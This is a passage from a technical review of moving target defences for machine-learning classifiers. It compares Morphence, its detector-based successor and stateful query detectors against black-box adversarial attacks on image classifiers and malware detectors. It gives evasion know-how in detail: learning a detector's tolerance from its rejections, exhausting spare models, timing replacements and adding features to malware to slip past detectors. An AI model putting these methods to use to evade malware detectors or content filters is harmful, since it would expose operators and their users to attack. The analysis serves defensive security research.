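Only one experiment isolates the effect of replacing pools. Amich and Eshete ran SPSA against the first pool, kept the altered images and sent them to the other four pools. About 87 per cent of the MNIST digits that had fooled the first pool failed to fool later ones, compared with only about 21 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

The MNIST figure is probably based on few examples. In the main experiment, SPSA lowered Morphence's accuracy on MNIST by only 1.3 points, or about 64 images out of 5,000. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by almost 20 points, or nearly 1,000 images. If the attack did about as well in the replay test, the 87 per cent was calculated from a few dozen examples. Replacement could also do little to help on MNIST, because the attack rarely worked on the first pool.

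Amich and Eshete also measured transfer within a pool. For every pair of students, they counted how many of the examples that fooled one also fooled the other, then averaged the results. None of these students had adversarial training, so the rates for a complete pool would differ.

| Students retrained on | MNIST: FGSM | MNIST: SPSA | CIFAR-10: FGSM | CIFAR-10: SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same images | 88% | 52% | 95% | 84% |
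| Differently transformed images | 80% | 40% | 86% | 78% |

Transforming the training images lowers transfer by 6 to 12 points, but most of the transfer remains on CIFAR-10. Between students, 78 per cent of SPSA examples transferred, very close to the 79 per cent that still worked after the operator replaced the whole pool. A new pool therefore seems to differ from the old one about as much as two students in the same pool differ from each other. This is to be expected, since the operator makes every student from the same base model by the same method.

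It also means that repeated replacement should not keep reducing the share of an attacker's examples that work. The fifth pool differs from the first no more than the second does, so an example that exploits a weakness of the base model should work about as well after forty replacements as after one. If the losses compounded instead, with each replacement eliminating 21 per cent of the examples still working, only 39 per cent would be left after four. An attacker could keep a set of CIFAR-10 examples for months and still expect most of them to work, unless the operator had changed the base model.

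Adding more noise (a higher λ) generally reduced transfer between students, but on MNIST it also reduced accuracy, both on ordinary images and under attack. The effect may also depend on where the noise is added. Bhardwaj and colleagues confined it to one type of component in each student, such as the attention layers. On household energy data, this moved the students' weights 9 to 34 per cent further apart than adding noise to the whole model did, and the pool's forecasts under attack were more accurate. On weather data, adding noise to the whole model worked better against two of the three attacks.

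Some operators can change the system they monitor as well as the model. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, used a regularly updated pool of models to detect falsified meter readings. The pool alone reached at most 94.2 per cent accuracy on adversarial attacks and required a lot of computation. They then also varied the electrical properties of some transmission lines, which changes the genuine readings. Accuracy rose above 99 per cent, and updating the models took less computation. The operator of an image classifier has nothing similar to adjust, because the appearance of the objects in the images doesn't depend on which model is in service.

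The CIFAR-10 survival rate is uncertain because of the size of the alterations. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is about 77 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Amich and Eshete specify that scale for MNIST. If it also applies to CIFAR-10, the limit is nearly five times the 16 steps at which, according to Wang and colleagues, distortion alone can cause errors. Some examples may have survived only because any model would be likely to misclassify such distorted images. With a stricter limit, the survival rate might be well below 79 per cent.

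### The budget that nobody enforced

In the replay test, the attacker could finish every search for adversarial examples on the first pool. The test therefore shows what happens to finished examples, but not whether replacing the pool interrupts a search. The main experiment does not show this either, given its SPSA settings.

SPSA adds small random patterns to an image and compares the classifier's scores. The attacker uses many such comparisons to estimate which way to change the image, moves it a little in that direction and estimates again. In the version in torchattacks, a public code library, the attacker tries to raise the score of the strongest wrong class relative to that of the true class. Amich and Eshete's appendix lists 128 samples per estimate and 10 steps. One image therefore takes 128 × 10 = 1,280 queries, or 2,560 if each sample is a pair of opposite patterns.

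Even the lower figure exceeds the budget of 1,000 queries per pool. If the attacker's queries had counted, the first pool would have expired before the search on the first image was over, and 5,000 images would have used up 6,400 pools, while Amich and Eshete had only five. They chose the budget by counting one query for each of the 5,000 test images, so they evidently did not enforce it against the attack.

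The Morphence paper attributes the SPSA results to the system's changing nature, which it says can disrupt a step-by-step search. That may be true of a system that enforces its query budget, but this experiment cannot show it. Morphence's large lead over adversarial training on MNIST, 97.8 against 59.4 per cent, more likely comes from the mixture of students and how the system chooses among them.

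Even an enforced budget of 1,000 queries might not have stopped SPSA. The attacker estimates the direction afresh at each step, so after a replacement they can continue from the partly altered image without the old answers. By the rule for progress that survives a reset, an attack that needs 1,280 queries and gets 1,000 per generation succeeds if more than about 22 per cent of its progress carries over. That seems likely on CIFAR-10, where 79 per cent of finished examples survive.

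The query budgets that an operator can sustain are also much larger than 1,000. An attacker who was the service's only user could complete 112 SPSA searches on a single pool with 144,000 queries, and more than 500 with 720,000. Rashid and Such later tested Morphence on malware instead of images, against attackers who expect replacement and try to discover its settings.

### Morphence-2.0

In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) kept the pools and the query budget but changed how the system chooses a student. They also tested PGD, an attack that takes many small steps where FGSM takes one. On CIFAR-10 the original Morphence classified only 10.3 per cent of PGD images correctly, compared with 10.1 per cent for an undefended model and 10 per cent for random guessing. Choosing by confidence had sent almost all the PGD images to the one or two of the ten students that had no adversarial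 training.

The new version first checks how unusual an image is, which is known as out-of-distribution detection. A detector called SSD learns features from ordinary training images, groups the images into clusters and measures how far a new image is from those clusters. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system uses the prediction of the most confident adversarially trained student. Otherwise it uses the prediction of the most confident of the remaining students.

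Amich and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 or 90 per cent of a sample of ordinary images fell below it. On MNIST the detector sent every ordinary image to the ordinary students and every FGSM and PGD image to the adversarially trained ones. CIFAR-10 was harder, as these accuracy figures for pools with nine adversarially trained students show.

| CIFAR-10 images | Original Morphence | Morphence-2.0, 95% threshold | Morphence-2.0, 90% threshold |
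|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.7% | 83.3% | 79.4% |
| FGSM | 38.8% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| PGD | 10.3% | 28.2% | 52.0% |
| C&W | 40.9% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| SPSA | 62.8% | 70.1% | 75.1% |

With the 95 per cent threshold, only 44 per cent of the PGD images reached the adversarially trained students. With the 90 per cent threshold, all of them did, but so did more of the ordinary images, which lowered ordinary accuracy by about four points.

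FGSM, PGD and C&W again used the base model to generate adversarial images, without accounting for the detector. An adaptive attacker would try to keep the altered image below the detector's threshold, which on CIFAR-10 would send it to the only student without adversarial training. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in 2017, in work that Amich and colleagues cite.

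The PGD results also cast doubt on the baseline used in both papers. The fixed model with adversarial training scored only 4.1 per cent against PGD on MNIST and 14.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, even though its training included PGD examples. A model that does so badly against an attack it trained on is a weak baseline, so Morphence's lead over it may overstate the benefit.

Amich and colleagues also report a replay test for Morphence-2.0, in which 87 per cent of old examples failed on MNIST and 21 per cent on CIFAR-10, the same as before. They probably carried over the earlier results. A new experiment would be unlikely to produce identical figures, because the detector changes which student answers and makes SPSA less successful. New pools still come from the same base model in the same way, so there is little reason to expect that far fewer CIFAR-10 examples would still work against them.

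## How many queries an attack on an image classifier needs

Amich and Eshete gave each Morphence pool a budget of 1,000 queries, and the budgets one builder can sustain may run to hundreds of thousands. Neither budget hinders an attacker who needs a few dozen queries per image. Published averages range from just over one query to 325,000. The average depends mostly on what the classifier returns and which models the attacker already has.

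### Labels, scores and surrogates

An attacker who sees only labels learns from each query which side of the decision boundary an image is on. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes HopSkipJump, a well-known attack of this type, as a repeating cycle. The attacker first keeps halving the distance between a misclassified image and the original until the altered image is close to the boundary. Ten halvings narrow its position to about a thousandth of the starting distance. The attacker then sends a batch of slightly different copies, uses the labels to estimate which way to move, takes a step and begins again. The batches use most of the queries.

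Newer label-only attacks skip the estimate. They change every pixel value by the same amount and search only for which values to raise and which to lower, flipping large blocks first and smaller ones later. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the first pattern from the image itself, which requires no queries. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, this pattern needed a change of 0.078 on average to fool a standard classifier, against 0.32 to 0.36 for random noise.

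An attacker learns more from a confidence score than from a label. If the score drops from 0.93 to 0.92, the attacker knows that the last change helped, even though the label is the same. Some attacks, such as SPSA, average many of these comparisons to estimate a slope. Square Attack instead recolours random squares in the image, keeps a change if the score moves in the right direction, and uses smaller squares as it goes on.

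A replacement that falls between two compared queries spoils the comparison. If a small alteration changes the score by 0.0001, but the new model's score for the same image differs from the old one's by 0.01, the estimated slope is about 100 times too steep and may have the wrong sign. One replacement spoils only one comparison, though. Farshadfar, Sadeghzadeh Mesgar and Jalili (2025), in *Divergent Twins Fencing*, propose spoiling many by switching between two models. They copy a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and retrain the copy for 30 to 40 minutes, so that it stays accurate on ordinary images but responds differently to noise. Both models stay in service, so an attacker could send each image several times and sort the answers by model.

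An attacker with surrogates first computes an attack on them, then uses queries only to correct it. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) uses 20 public image classifiers as surrogates. The attacker computes a change to the image that fools all 20 and sends the result to the target. If it fails, the attacker gives one surrogate more or less weight, computes a new change and tries again. The attacker therefore searches over 20 weights, while other attacks search over the roughly 150,000 pixel values of an ImageNet photograph. Earlier hybrid attacks, including one by Suya and colleagues, also used the target's answers to update the surrogates, but Cai and colleagues think this helps only slightly.

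### Counts per image

The table shows how many searches of average length fit into three query budgets if the attacker can use the whole budget. "13 steps" means that no pixel value changes by more than 13 out of 255. Forcing a particular wrong class is harder than getting any wrong class. The oldest figures come from *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019). The figures from Feng and colleagues are for attackers who opened a new account after every ban, so their searches continued much as they would against an undefended model. The table leaves out the 50 or so queries these attackers used to test for a defence.

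| Attack | Test | Average queries | Success | Searches per 100 | Per 1,000 | Per 100,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (labels) | CIFAR-10, 13 steps, particular class | 325,200 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Chen and colleagues |
| Boundary Attack (labels) | CIFAR-10, 13 steps, particular class | 14,720 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 6 | Chen and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump (labels) | CIFAR-10, limit on overall change, particular class | about 1,010 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 99 | Feng and colleagues |
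| Square Attack (scores) | CIFAR-10, 13 steps, any wrong class | about 17 | 98% | 5 | 58 | 5,900 | Feng and colleagues |
| TREMBA (scores and surrogates) | ImageNet, 16 steps, particular class | 70–100 | 85–91% | 1 | 10–14 | 1,000–1,400 | Cai and colleagues |
| Surrogate search (scores and surrogates) | ImageNet, 16 steps, particular class | 1.8–3.0 | 96–99.7% | 33–55 | 330–550 | 33,000–55,000 | Cai and colleagues |
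| RayS (labels) | ImageNet, 13 steps, any wrong class | 522 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 190 | Liu and colleagues |
| Pattern search (labels) | ImageNet, 13 steps, any wrong class | 180 | 100% | 0 | 5 | 555 | Liu and colleagues |

Replacing the classifier after 100,000 queries therefore stops only the oldest and slowest of these attacks. Replacing it after 1,000 queries still allows at least one average search by every method except the three older label-only attacks.

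An operator shouldn't base a safe threshold on a single test, because the number of queries the same attack needs can vary widely between tests. HopSkipJump needed about 1,010 queries in the table. Liu and colleagues found that when the change to each pixel of an ImageNet photograph was limited, HopSkipJump fooled the classifier on only 21 per cent of images within 5,000 queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that the attack needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries.

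Most searches take fewer queries than the average. Liu and colleagues fooled the classifier on 66 per cent of images within 100 queries, 97.5 per cent within 1,000 and all of them within 3,000. Half the successful searches took no more than 39 queries. If each new attempt on an image were independent of the last, replacing the model every 100 queries would help the attacker, cutting the average from 180 queries to about 83 by the reset formula. Independence is unlikely, because some images are harder to alter and will probably stay hard for the next classifier.

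An attacker who needs only one image out of many to pass can avoid the hard ones. With a setting chosen beforehand, the same attack succeeded on 37 per cent of images within ten queries, after six on average. If the attacker drops every image that hasn't worked by the tenth query, each success costs

(0.37 × 6 + 0.63 × 10) / 0.37 ≈ 23 queries.

No search lasts longer than ten queries, so even a budget of 100 would rarely interrupt one.

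Commercial services were no harder to attack. Liu and colleagues attacked image-labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga with success rates of 75 to 100 per cent, using about 20 queries per image. Adversarially trained classifiers were more resistant. Within 1,000 queries, the attack fooled them on about half the ImageNet images and under a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images.

Some recent attacks accept a larger visible change in return for fewer queries or better results. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses an image generator to alter the picture, without limiting how much each pixel can change. With 120 queries per step, four versions of the attack cut the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers to between 12 and 17 per cent. The total number of queries is 120 times the number of steps, so these figures aren't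 directly comparable with those in the table.

### What an attacker with surrogates loses

In Cai and colleagues' tests on one classifier, VGG-19, the first query succeeded for 54 per cent of images, before the attacker had learned anything from the target. Using up to 50 queries to adjust the weights on the attacker's 20 surrogate models raised that to 96 per cent. When the operator replaces the classifier, the attacker loses those adjustments but keeps the surrogates. Finding new weights takes a few more queries, and the attacker can retry the images that failed on the old classifier.

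The attacker may keep the adjustments even when the classifier is replaced. For targets that return only labels, Cai and colleagues ran the search in advance against a surrogate, one of their own models, and saved every altered image. They then tried the saved images on the target in order. Neither the images nor their order depended on the target's answers. The method fooled five of six classifiers almost every time. On the sixth, a vision transformer built very differently from most of the surrogates, the success rate rose from 18 to 63 per cent.

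An operator might therefore gain more by making the next classifier unlike the public models than by replacing classifiers often. The attacker can respond by adding surrogates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, note that many trained models are freely available online and that attacks built on more of them transfer better. More surrogates normally take more computing time, about 18 seconds per query for 20 surrogates in Cai and colleagues' set-up, but Yang and colleagues limit this time by using a different small selection at each step.

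These success rates probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that tests in which the attacker knows the target's training data or number of classes overstate how well attacks transfer. Most of Cai and colleagues' surrogates and targets came from one public library, and all were trained on ImageNet. They also fooled Google's service, whose training data they did not know, on 91 per cent of images with an average of 2.9 queries. But they counted any change in the top label as a success, even if the correct label only dropped to second place.

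Attackers without suitable public models have to train a surrogate on the target's answers, which takes far more queries. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the best earlier method fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier 55 per cent of the time with at most 150,000 queries. Replacing the classifier after 100,000 queries would interrupt that data collection, but the answers already recorded would still be of some use to the attacker.

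### Detecting runs of similar queries

The main alternative to replacing the classifier is to detect the attack, since a query attack sends many nearly identical images. Chen and colleagues store each user's recent queries, reduce every image to 256 numbers and flag a query if its average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries is too small. They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary training images. When a query is flagged, the operator bans the account and clears its history.

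The Boundary Attack set off 288 detections for each adversarial example, so an attacker would have needed about 288 accounts. Chen and colleagues also tried disguising the queries, for instance by changing the brightness or passing each image through a neural network that alters it without changing its class. The best disguise cut the number of detections to 97 and worked for 76 per cent of images. Attacks that use fewer queries have since made the need for accounts a weak obstacle. Feng and colleagues got past the same detector with 21 accounts for HopSkipJump and two for Square Attack.

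*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with recent queries from all accounts, so spreading an attack over many accounts doesn't help an attacker avoid detection. The detector rounds the pixel values, computes a short code for each of many small segments of the image, and flags the image if it shares too many codes with an earlier one. It caught most attacks within two to six queries, and rejecting the flagged queries reduced the attacks' success rate to zero.

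Feng and colleagues then used the detector's rejections to evade it. An attacker learns from each rejection that two images were too similar. After enough rejections, the attacker knows how far apart queries must be and can run a familiar attack with wider spacing. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, this worked 99 per cent of the time with NES, in 1,540 queries on average, and 93 per cent with Square Attack, in 218. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump succeeded half the time and took about 27,600 queries. The extra queries would cost an attacker between 1 and 18 dollars at commercial prices.

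Making Blacklight stricter raised its false alarms from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of ordinary images, but every attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of detectors like Blacklight.

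Newer detectors check for more than pairs of similar queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links each query to its most similar predecessor and checks whether the resulting graph has the shape of an attack. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports catching six of Feng and colleagues' adaptive attacks, none of which succeeded, after three queries on average. Lee and colleagues add a test of whether the classifier's scores follow a trend over a run of similar images. The scores follow a trend in an attack, because each query builds on the last answer, but not in stills from a fixed camera. Blacklight, on its default settings, flagged 96 to 100 per cent of these harmless camera sequences, while Lee and colleagues' detector flagged none and caught every attack sequence.

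Lee and colleagues also report that adaptive attacks never succeeded against their detector within 50,000 queries. But their versions of these attacks may have been weak, because they never beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 either, whereas Feng and colleagues report success rates there of 82 per cent for HopSkipJump and 98 per cent for the Boundary Attack. Lee and colleagues also did not test the pattern search by Liu and colleagues. That attack escaped Blacklight entirely once the attacker added random noise to each query, and it fooled the classifier on 43 per cent of images within 100 queries.

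Surrogates help an attacker evade detection as well as replacement. The detector by Lee and colleagues examines the scores only after 15 similar queries, and the one by Chen and colleagues needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so an attack that takes two or three queries ends before either can detect it. Blacklight can flag an attack's second query, but not its first.

### Alarms as the trigger for replacement

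Counting a detector's alarms instead of all queries would greatly reduce the number of replacements needed. Suppose a service receives a million honest queries a day, and the detector Blacklight flags 0.2 per cent of them and 90 per cent of an attacker's. If the operator replaces the model after 100 alarms, honest traffic alone causes 20 replacements a day, and no attacker whom the detector recognises gets more than about 111 queries against any one model. To guarantee the same limit by counting all queries, the operator would have to set *Q*<sub>max</sub> at 111 and replace the model about 9,000 times a day. At two hours per model, counting alarms would require two builders instead of 750.

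The saving depends on the attacker raising alarms. If they raise none, the operator replaces the classifier only after honest users have caused 100 false alarms, which takes 50,000 queries, so the trigger works like a fixed query count. An attacker with 2 per cent of the traffic could send about 1,000 queries per generation, enough for five average pattern searches. The operator would still need regular resets, as Evans and colleagues advised for memory layouts.

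Feng and colleagues' attacker deliberately provokes rejections while measuring the detector's tolerance. Counting those rejections as alarms could bring the next classifier replacement closer, which rejecting the queries alone would not do. But the attacker would still know what the detector tolerates after the classifier is replaced, so the operator should change the detector's settings as well.

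An alarm count is also easier to abuse. About 111 copies of one image would use up a generation, and 560 would put the last of five spare models into service. With the raw budget of 7,200 queries from the earlier example, the attacker needed 36,000 queries to reach the last spare. A camera that sends similar frames all day could also trigger these replacements by accident.

Query detection and model replacement may work better together on a fixed schedule. A detector can't store queries forever, and an attacker can wait until it deletes them. Chen and colleagues calculate that their best attack, which is detected 97 times, would take over a year if the detector kept queries for 100 hours. If it kept the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker could flush them out with random images for about 1,500 dollars. If the operator also replaced the model each time the stored queries expired, the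 attack would stretch over about 97 generations of the model. By the rule for surviving progress, it would then succeed only if about 99 per cent of the progress carried over each time.

Opening more accounts helps an attacker no more against a count of alarms than against a count of all queries, as long as the count covers all users and the detector compares their queries in a shared store.

The operator of a filter that blocks content could count blocked uploads towards replacement, which is simpler than using a similarity detector. In 2023 Debenedetti and colleagues argued that attacks should be measured by the number of queries the classifier flags as bad, since those are the ones that get an account suspended. Counting flagged queries would not work for a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, because none of its labels are suspicious.

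An attacker can have fewer queries blocked by making more queries in total. Suppose the decision boundary lies at one of 1,000 positions between an image that passes the filter and the one the attacker wants to get through. Halving the remaining range each time finds the boundary in ten queries, about five of which the filter blocks. Moving one position at a time from the side that passes causes only one block but can take 1,000 queries. An attacker who is allowed two blocks needs at most 45 queries, by moving in large jumps until the first block and then in single steps from the last position that passed. A limit on blocked queries therefore has to be very tight to make the search much longer.

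## Malware detectors: replacement tested against attackers who expect it

Amich and Eshete tested Morphence on images and never enforced its query budget against an attack. Rashid and Such independently tested it on malware, alongside three other moving target defences. Their attackers don't know that the detector changes, but one attack allows for the possibility. In a separate experiment, Rashid and Such tried to find out when the changes happen.

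### Four defences, two of which make new models

Only DeepMTD and Morphence regenerate their models. MTDeep and StratDef choose among fixed models each time a query arrives. Rashid and Such sent each defence the same inputs 100 times and compared the answers to see how much the defence changed in practice.

| Defence | Design | New models? | Answers to repeated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | Retrains 20 networks when the system is idle | Yes | Hardly varied |
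| Morphence | Replaces four students after 1,000 queries | Yes | Stayed the same until the budget ran out |
| MTDeep | Chooses among five networks | No | Hardly varied |
| StratDef | Chooses among models of several types | No | Varied by 5.7% on one dataset and 2.7% on another |

Two of the four defences behaved almost like fixed detectors. MTDeep can choose between networks at random, but its optimiser settled on a single one. Rashid and Such suspect that DeepMTD was not regenerating its models effectively. Morphence is therefore the only defence whose results provide much evidence about replacement. Its pool had four student models, three of them adversarially trained, whereas Amich and Eshete used ten in their main tests.

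For comparison, the study included one fixed network with adversarial training and two fixed groups of models. One group used majority voting and the other used veto voting, which rejects a program if any model classifies it as malware.

Rashid and Such (2022) designed the fourth defence, StratDef, themselves, specifically for malware. Morphence and DeepMTD come from image recognition, so the comparison may favour StratDef.

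### Programs as lists of features

The detectors in this study classify a program without running it, using a list of its features, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), so an attacker can't change one by a tiny amount, as they could with the brightness of a pixel.

Adding a feature without breaking the malware is fairly easy, because code that never runs can contain almost any function call. Removing one is harder, although encrypting a network address can hide it from the detector. On the two Android datasets, DREBIN and AndroZoo, Rashid and Such let the attacker make most additions and some removals. On SLEIPNIR, the Windows dataset, they allowed only additions, which made the attack harder.

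Two simulated attackers tried to disguise about 230 malware samples from each dataset. The black-box attacker sees only whether the detector labels a program harmless or malicious. The grey-box attacker also has the detector's training data, perhaps from a leak, but not its parameters or settings.

The main measure is the evasion rate. For transfer attacks, this is the percentage of adversarial examples that fool the detector among those that fooled the attacker's surrogates. Examples that failed on the surrogates aren't counted, so a rate of 96 per cent doesn't mean that an attacker can disguise 96 per cent of all malware. One of the SLEIPNIR results is based on fewer than ten successful examples.

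| | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per program | 58,975 | 22,761 | 10,000 |
| Black-box transfer attacks: average evasion | 56% | 12.9% | 50.3% |
| Black-box transfer attacks: highest | 96.3% | 42.3% | 96.1% |
| Black-box query attack: average evasion | 72% | 69% | 90.3% |
| Black-box query attack: highest | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Queries needed against most defences | under 100 | under 150 | under 100 |
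| Grey-box query attack: average evasion | 84.6% | 91% | 79.6% |
| Grey-box query attack: highest | 99% | 94% | 100% |

The number of features made little difference. When Rashid and Such cut the list to 500 features, the grey-box query attack still fooled an ordinary network every time on both datasets they tried.

### Transfer attacks across a replacement

In the strongest transfer attack, the attacker sends an example to the detector only if it fools at least three of four surrogates (a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network). This check is meant to handle a changing target, since an example that fools several kinds of model is more likely to fool whichever one the detector is using. On the Android data, it raised evasion to over 65 per cent against most defences, from about 50 per cent with older methods.

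To train the surrogates, the black-box attacker recorded the detector's outputs for between 1,423 and 1,513 programs. This exceeds Morphence's query budget, so if the pool was fresh at the start, roughly a third of the outputs came from its replacement. Rashid and Such found that the attack could still succeed, which fits the expectation that most recorded outputs stay valid after a replacement.

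Attackers usually needed far fewer answers than the limit allowed. On AndroZoo, they evaded nearly all the moving target defences more than 80 per cent of the time once they had recorded about 100 answers, a tenth of the limit. On the Android datasets, the evasion rate was already around 40 per cent after two answers. Surrogates trained on two programs can't have learned much about a particular detector, so these adversarial examples must exploit weaknesses that detectors trained on such data tend to share.

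SLEIPNIR was the exception, with transfer attacks evading Morphence only about 1 per cent of the time, averaged over the methods. Morphence's results there also varied more than those of other defences as the attacker recorded more answers, which Rashid and Such attribute to the regeneration of its models. Replacement can't fully explain the low evasion rate, because Morphence also held up well on SLEIPNIR against the grey-box attacker, who trains surrogates on the original data without querying the detector.

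The grey-box attacker also tried reusing the same set of changes on several malware samples. On average, this worked only 20 per cent of the time on DREBIN and less than 5 per cent on the other two datasets, so most samples needed their own search.

### Why a budget of 1,000 hardly matters

In the query attack, the attacker changes the malware one feature at a time, mostly by adding features from harmless programs, and sends it to the detector after each change. Rashid and Such capped each attack at 500 queries, half the number after which Morphence replaces its classifiers. Morphence did slightly better than the other moving target defences, especially when the cap was low, but attacks could still evade it, particularly the grey-box attack.

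Suppose an attack needs 100 queries and the attacker is the detector's only user. If the attack starts at a random point in a generation, there is about a one in ten chance that a replacement interrupts it. An interrupted attacker who has to start again has wasted 50 queries on average, so replacement raises the average number of queries needed from 100 to 105.

In a busy service, an attacker who sends 2 per cent of the traffic would get only 20 queries per generation of the classifier. This would stop an attack that needs 100 queries if each replacement erased the attacker's progress.

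Replacing the detector erases very little of this attack's progress, though. The grey-box attacker ranks features in advance by how common they are in harmless software and adds them in that order, while the black-box attacker picks them at random. Both use the detector's answer to decide when to stop, but not to choose the next feature, so after a replacement they can keep all the features added so far and carry on.

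By the rule for surviving progress, an attacker who needs 100 queries and gets 20 per generation succeeds if more than 80 per cent of the progress carries over. That much is likely to carry over if the new models treat the same features as signs of harmless software as the old ones did. In that case, even a much smaller budget might fail to stop the attack. A budget of 50 would also require twenty times as many new pools as a budget of 1,000.

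### Sending the same example again

Rashid and Such also sent each successful example 100 times and counted how often it passed, which they call the repeat evasion rate.

The evasion rate was 100 per cent for Morphence, DeepMTD, MTDeep and the voting defences. Only StratDef had a lower rate, averaging 95 per cent on DREBIN, 53 per cent on SLEIPNIR and 65.4 per cent on AndroZoo for black-box transfer attacks. Even at 53 per cent, an attacker who can send the same file twice has a 78 per cent chance of getting it through at least once, if the detector chooses its model independently each time.

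For Morphence, the measure provides little evidence about how often adversarial examples survive replacement, so the result is not a survival rate. Morphence replaces its pool of models after 1,000 queries, and each run repeated the example only 100 times, so most runs would have tested it only against the pool it had already fooled.

The perfect score suggests that either many examples survived replacement or the pool rarely changed during the runs. If the repeats counted towards the budget, the pool should have been replaced during about one run in ten, on average halfway through. If every new pool had then caught the old examples, the average score would have been about 95 per cent.

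### More false alarms

Morphence and veto voting had higher false positive rates than most of the other defences, meaning they labelled more harmless programs as malicious. Rashid and Such tested each defence on more than 1,000 programs and varied the share that were adversarial from 10 to 90 per cent. Half of the remaining programs were harmless. At 90 per cent, the rate was based on only about 50 harmless programs, so small differences there mean little, but the two defences had higher rates than most of the others at every setting.

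Most files a malware detector scans are harmless, so a high false positive rate produces many false alarms. Each extra percentage point adds 10,000 false alarms per million harmless files.

It also makes the evasion results harder to compare. A detector that rejects more programs of every kind will also reject more adversarial examples. For example, transfer attacks never evaded veto voting on SLEIPNIR, but its false positive rate was much higher than most. Some of Morphence's success on the same data may have a similar cause. A fairer test would adjust all the detectors to the same false positive rate before attacking them.

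### Finding the budget by repetition

Morphence's answer to a given input can change only when it replaces its pool of classifiers. An attacker can therefore submit one input repeatedly and note when the answer changes. The number of queries between two changes must be a multiple of the query budget, which is the number of queries answered before each replacement, so the shortest gap is an upper limit on the budget.

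Rashid and Such sent one input to Morphence 10,000 times. It gave a different answer from about query 3,000 to 5,000, and again from about 7,000 to 8,000. They concluded that the pool changed after about 1,000 queries or fewer.

The plot clearly supports the upper limit, because the stretch from 7,000 to 8,000 must contain at least one complete generation. The gaps alone would also fit a budget of 500. But the input would then have met twenty pools, and the two pools in each of the ten blocks of 1,000 queries would have had to give the same answer. If each pool independently gives the less common answer 30 per cent of the time, as in the plot, the chance of that is about 0.4 per cent. The estimate of 1,000 is well founded, although it comes from one input on a plot with coarse divisions.

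Rashid and Such set the budget themselves, so they knew the answer beforehand. An outsider might pick an input on which every pool agrees and learn nothing. Other users' queries would also distort the result, since the attacker can count only their own. The attacker would still learn the number they need, which is how many queries they can send per generation at current traffic, but that number would change from hour to hour.

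Knowing the budget helps an attacker little if the attack needs only 100 queries. Starting just after a replacement would save five queries on average, so it would take 2,000 attacks to make up for the 10,000 queries used to find the budget. An attack that needs 900 queries takes about 405 more on average if its start isn't timed, so 25 attacks would make up for the search. Leaked settings therefore matter most when the budget is only slightly larger than the number of queries the attack needs. The attacker also has to know when the last replacement took place.

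### When to replace, and other advice

Four recommendations follow from the study, along with a general warning to check that a defence actually changes once in service. The support comes from differences among existing designs, because Rashid and Such did not build a defence that follows the advice and compare it with one that doesn't.

They advise operators not to let users' activity alone determine when the models change, because this makes the system an easy target. Operators could instead replace models after a period of time or at random. The argument is strongest against flooding, because an attacker can exhaust Morphence's spare pools by sending queries but can't speed up a timer. A timer also replaces models on a quiet service, where 1,000 queries might take weeks to arrive.

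Replacing the classifier on a timer, rather than after a set number of queries, gives a faster attacker more queries per generation. An attacker who sends one query a second gets 3,600 between hourly replacements, and an attack that needs 100 takes less than two minutes. If a service that answers 100 queries a second instead replaces its classifier after every 1,000, each generation lasts ten seconds and the same attacker gets about ten queries. A regular timer is also no harder to discover than a query count, since the attacker can repeat one input and time when the output changes.

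Combining the two triggers would limit both how long each classifier is in use and how many queries it answers, but an attacker could again use up the spares by sending enough queries. The operator would need to cap how often the query count can trigger a replacement.

Malware detectors often already change on a schedule. *More Is Never Less* (2026) tests detectors that learn from new samples every month, over 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024, with five attacks on each month's version. Monthly updates keep up with new malware, but they are far too infrequent to interrupt an attack of 100 queries. The paper's own detector is designed to resist attacks that add features. It is monotone, which means that adding something to a program can't make it look more harmless, so every version directly addresses the weakness those attacks exploit.

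The second recommendation is to use more diverse models, including types other than neural networks. Rashid and Such credit the better results of both StratDef and Morphence partly to such a mixture. This is puzzling for Morphence, because they describe all its students as coming from one base model. The voting defences also used the same models as StratDef, yet majority voting offered minimal protection against the query attack, so how a defence combines its models seems to matter at least as much as how different they are.

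Using more models did not by itself make a defence more robust. Rashid and Such point out in the 2025 journal version that DeepMTD, which used 20 models, was less robust than Morphence, which used four.

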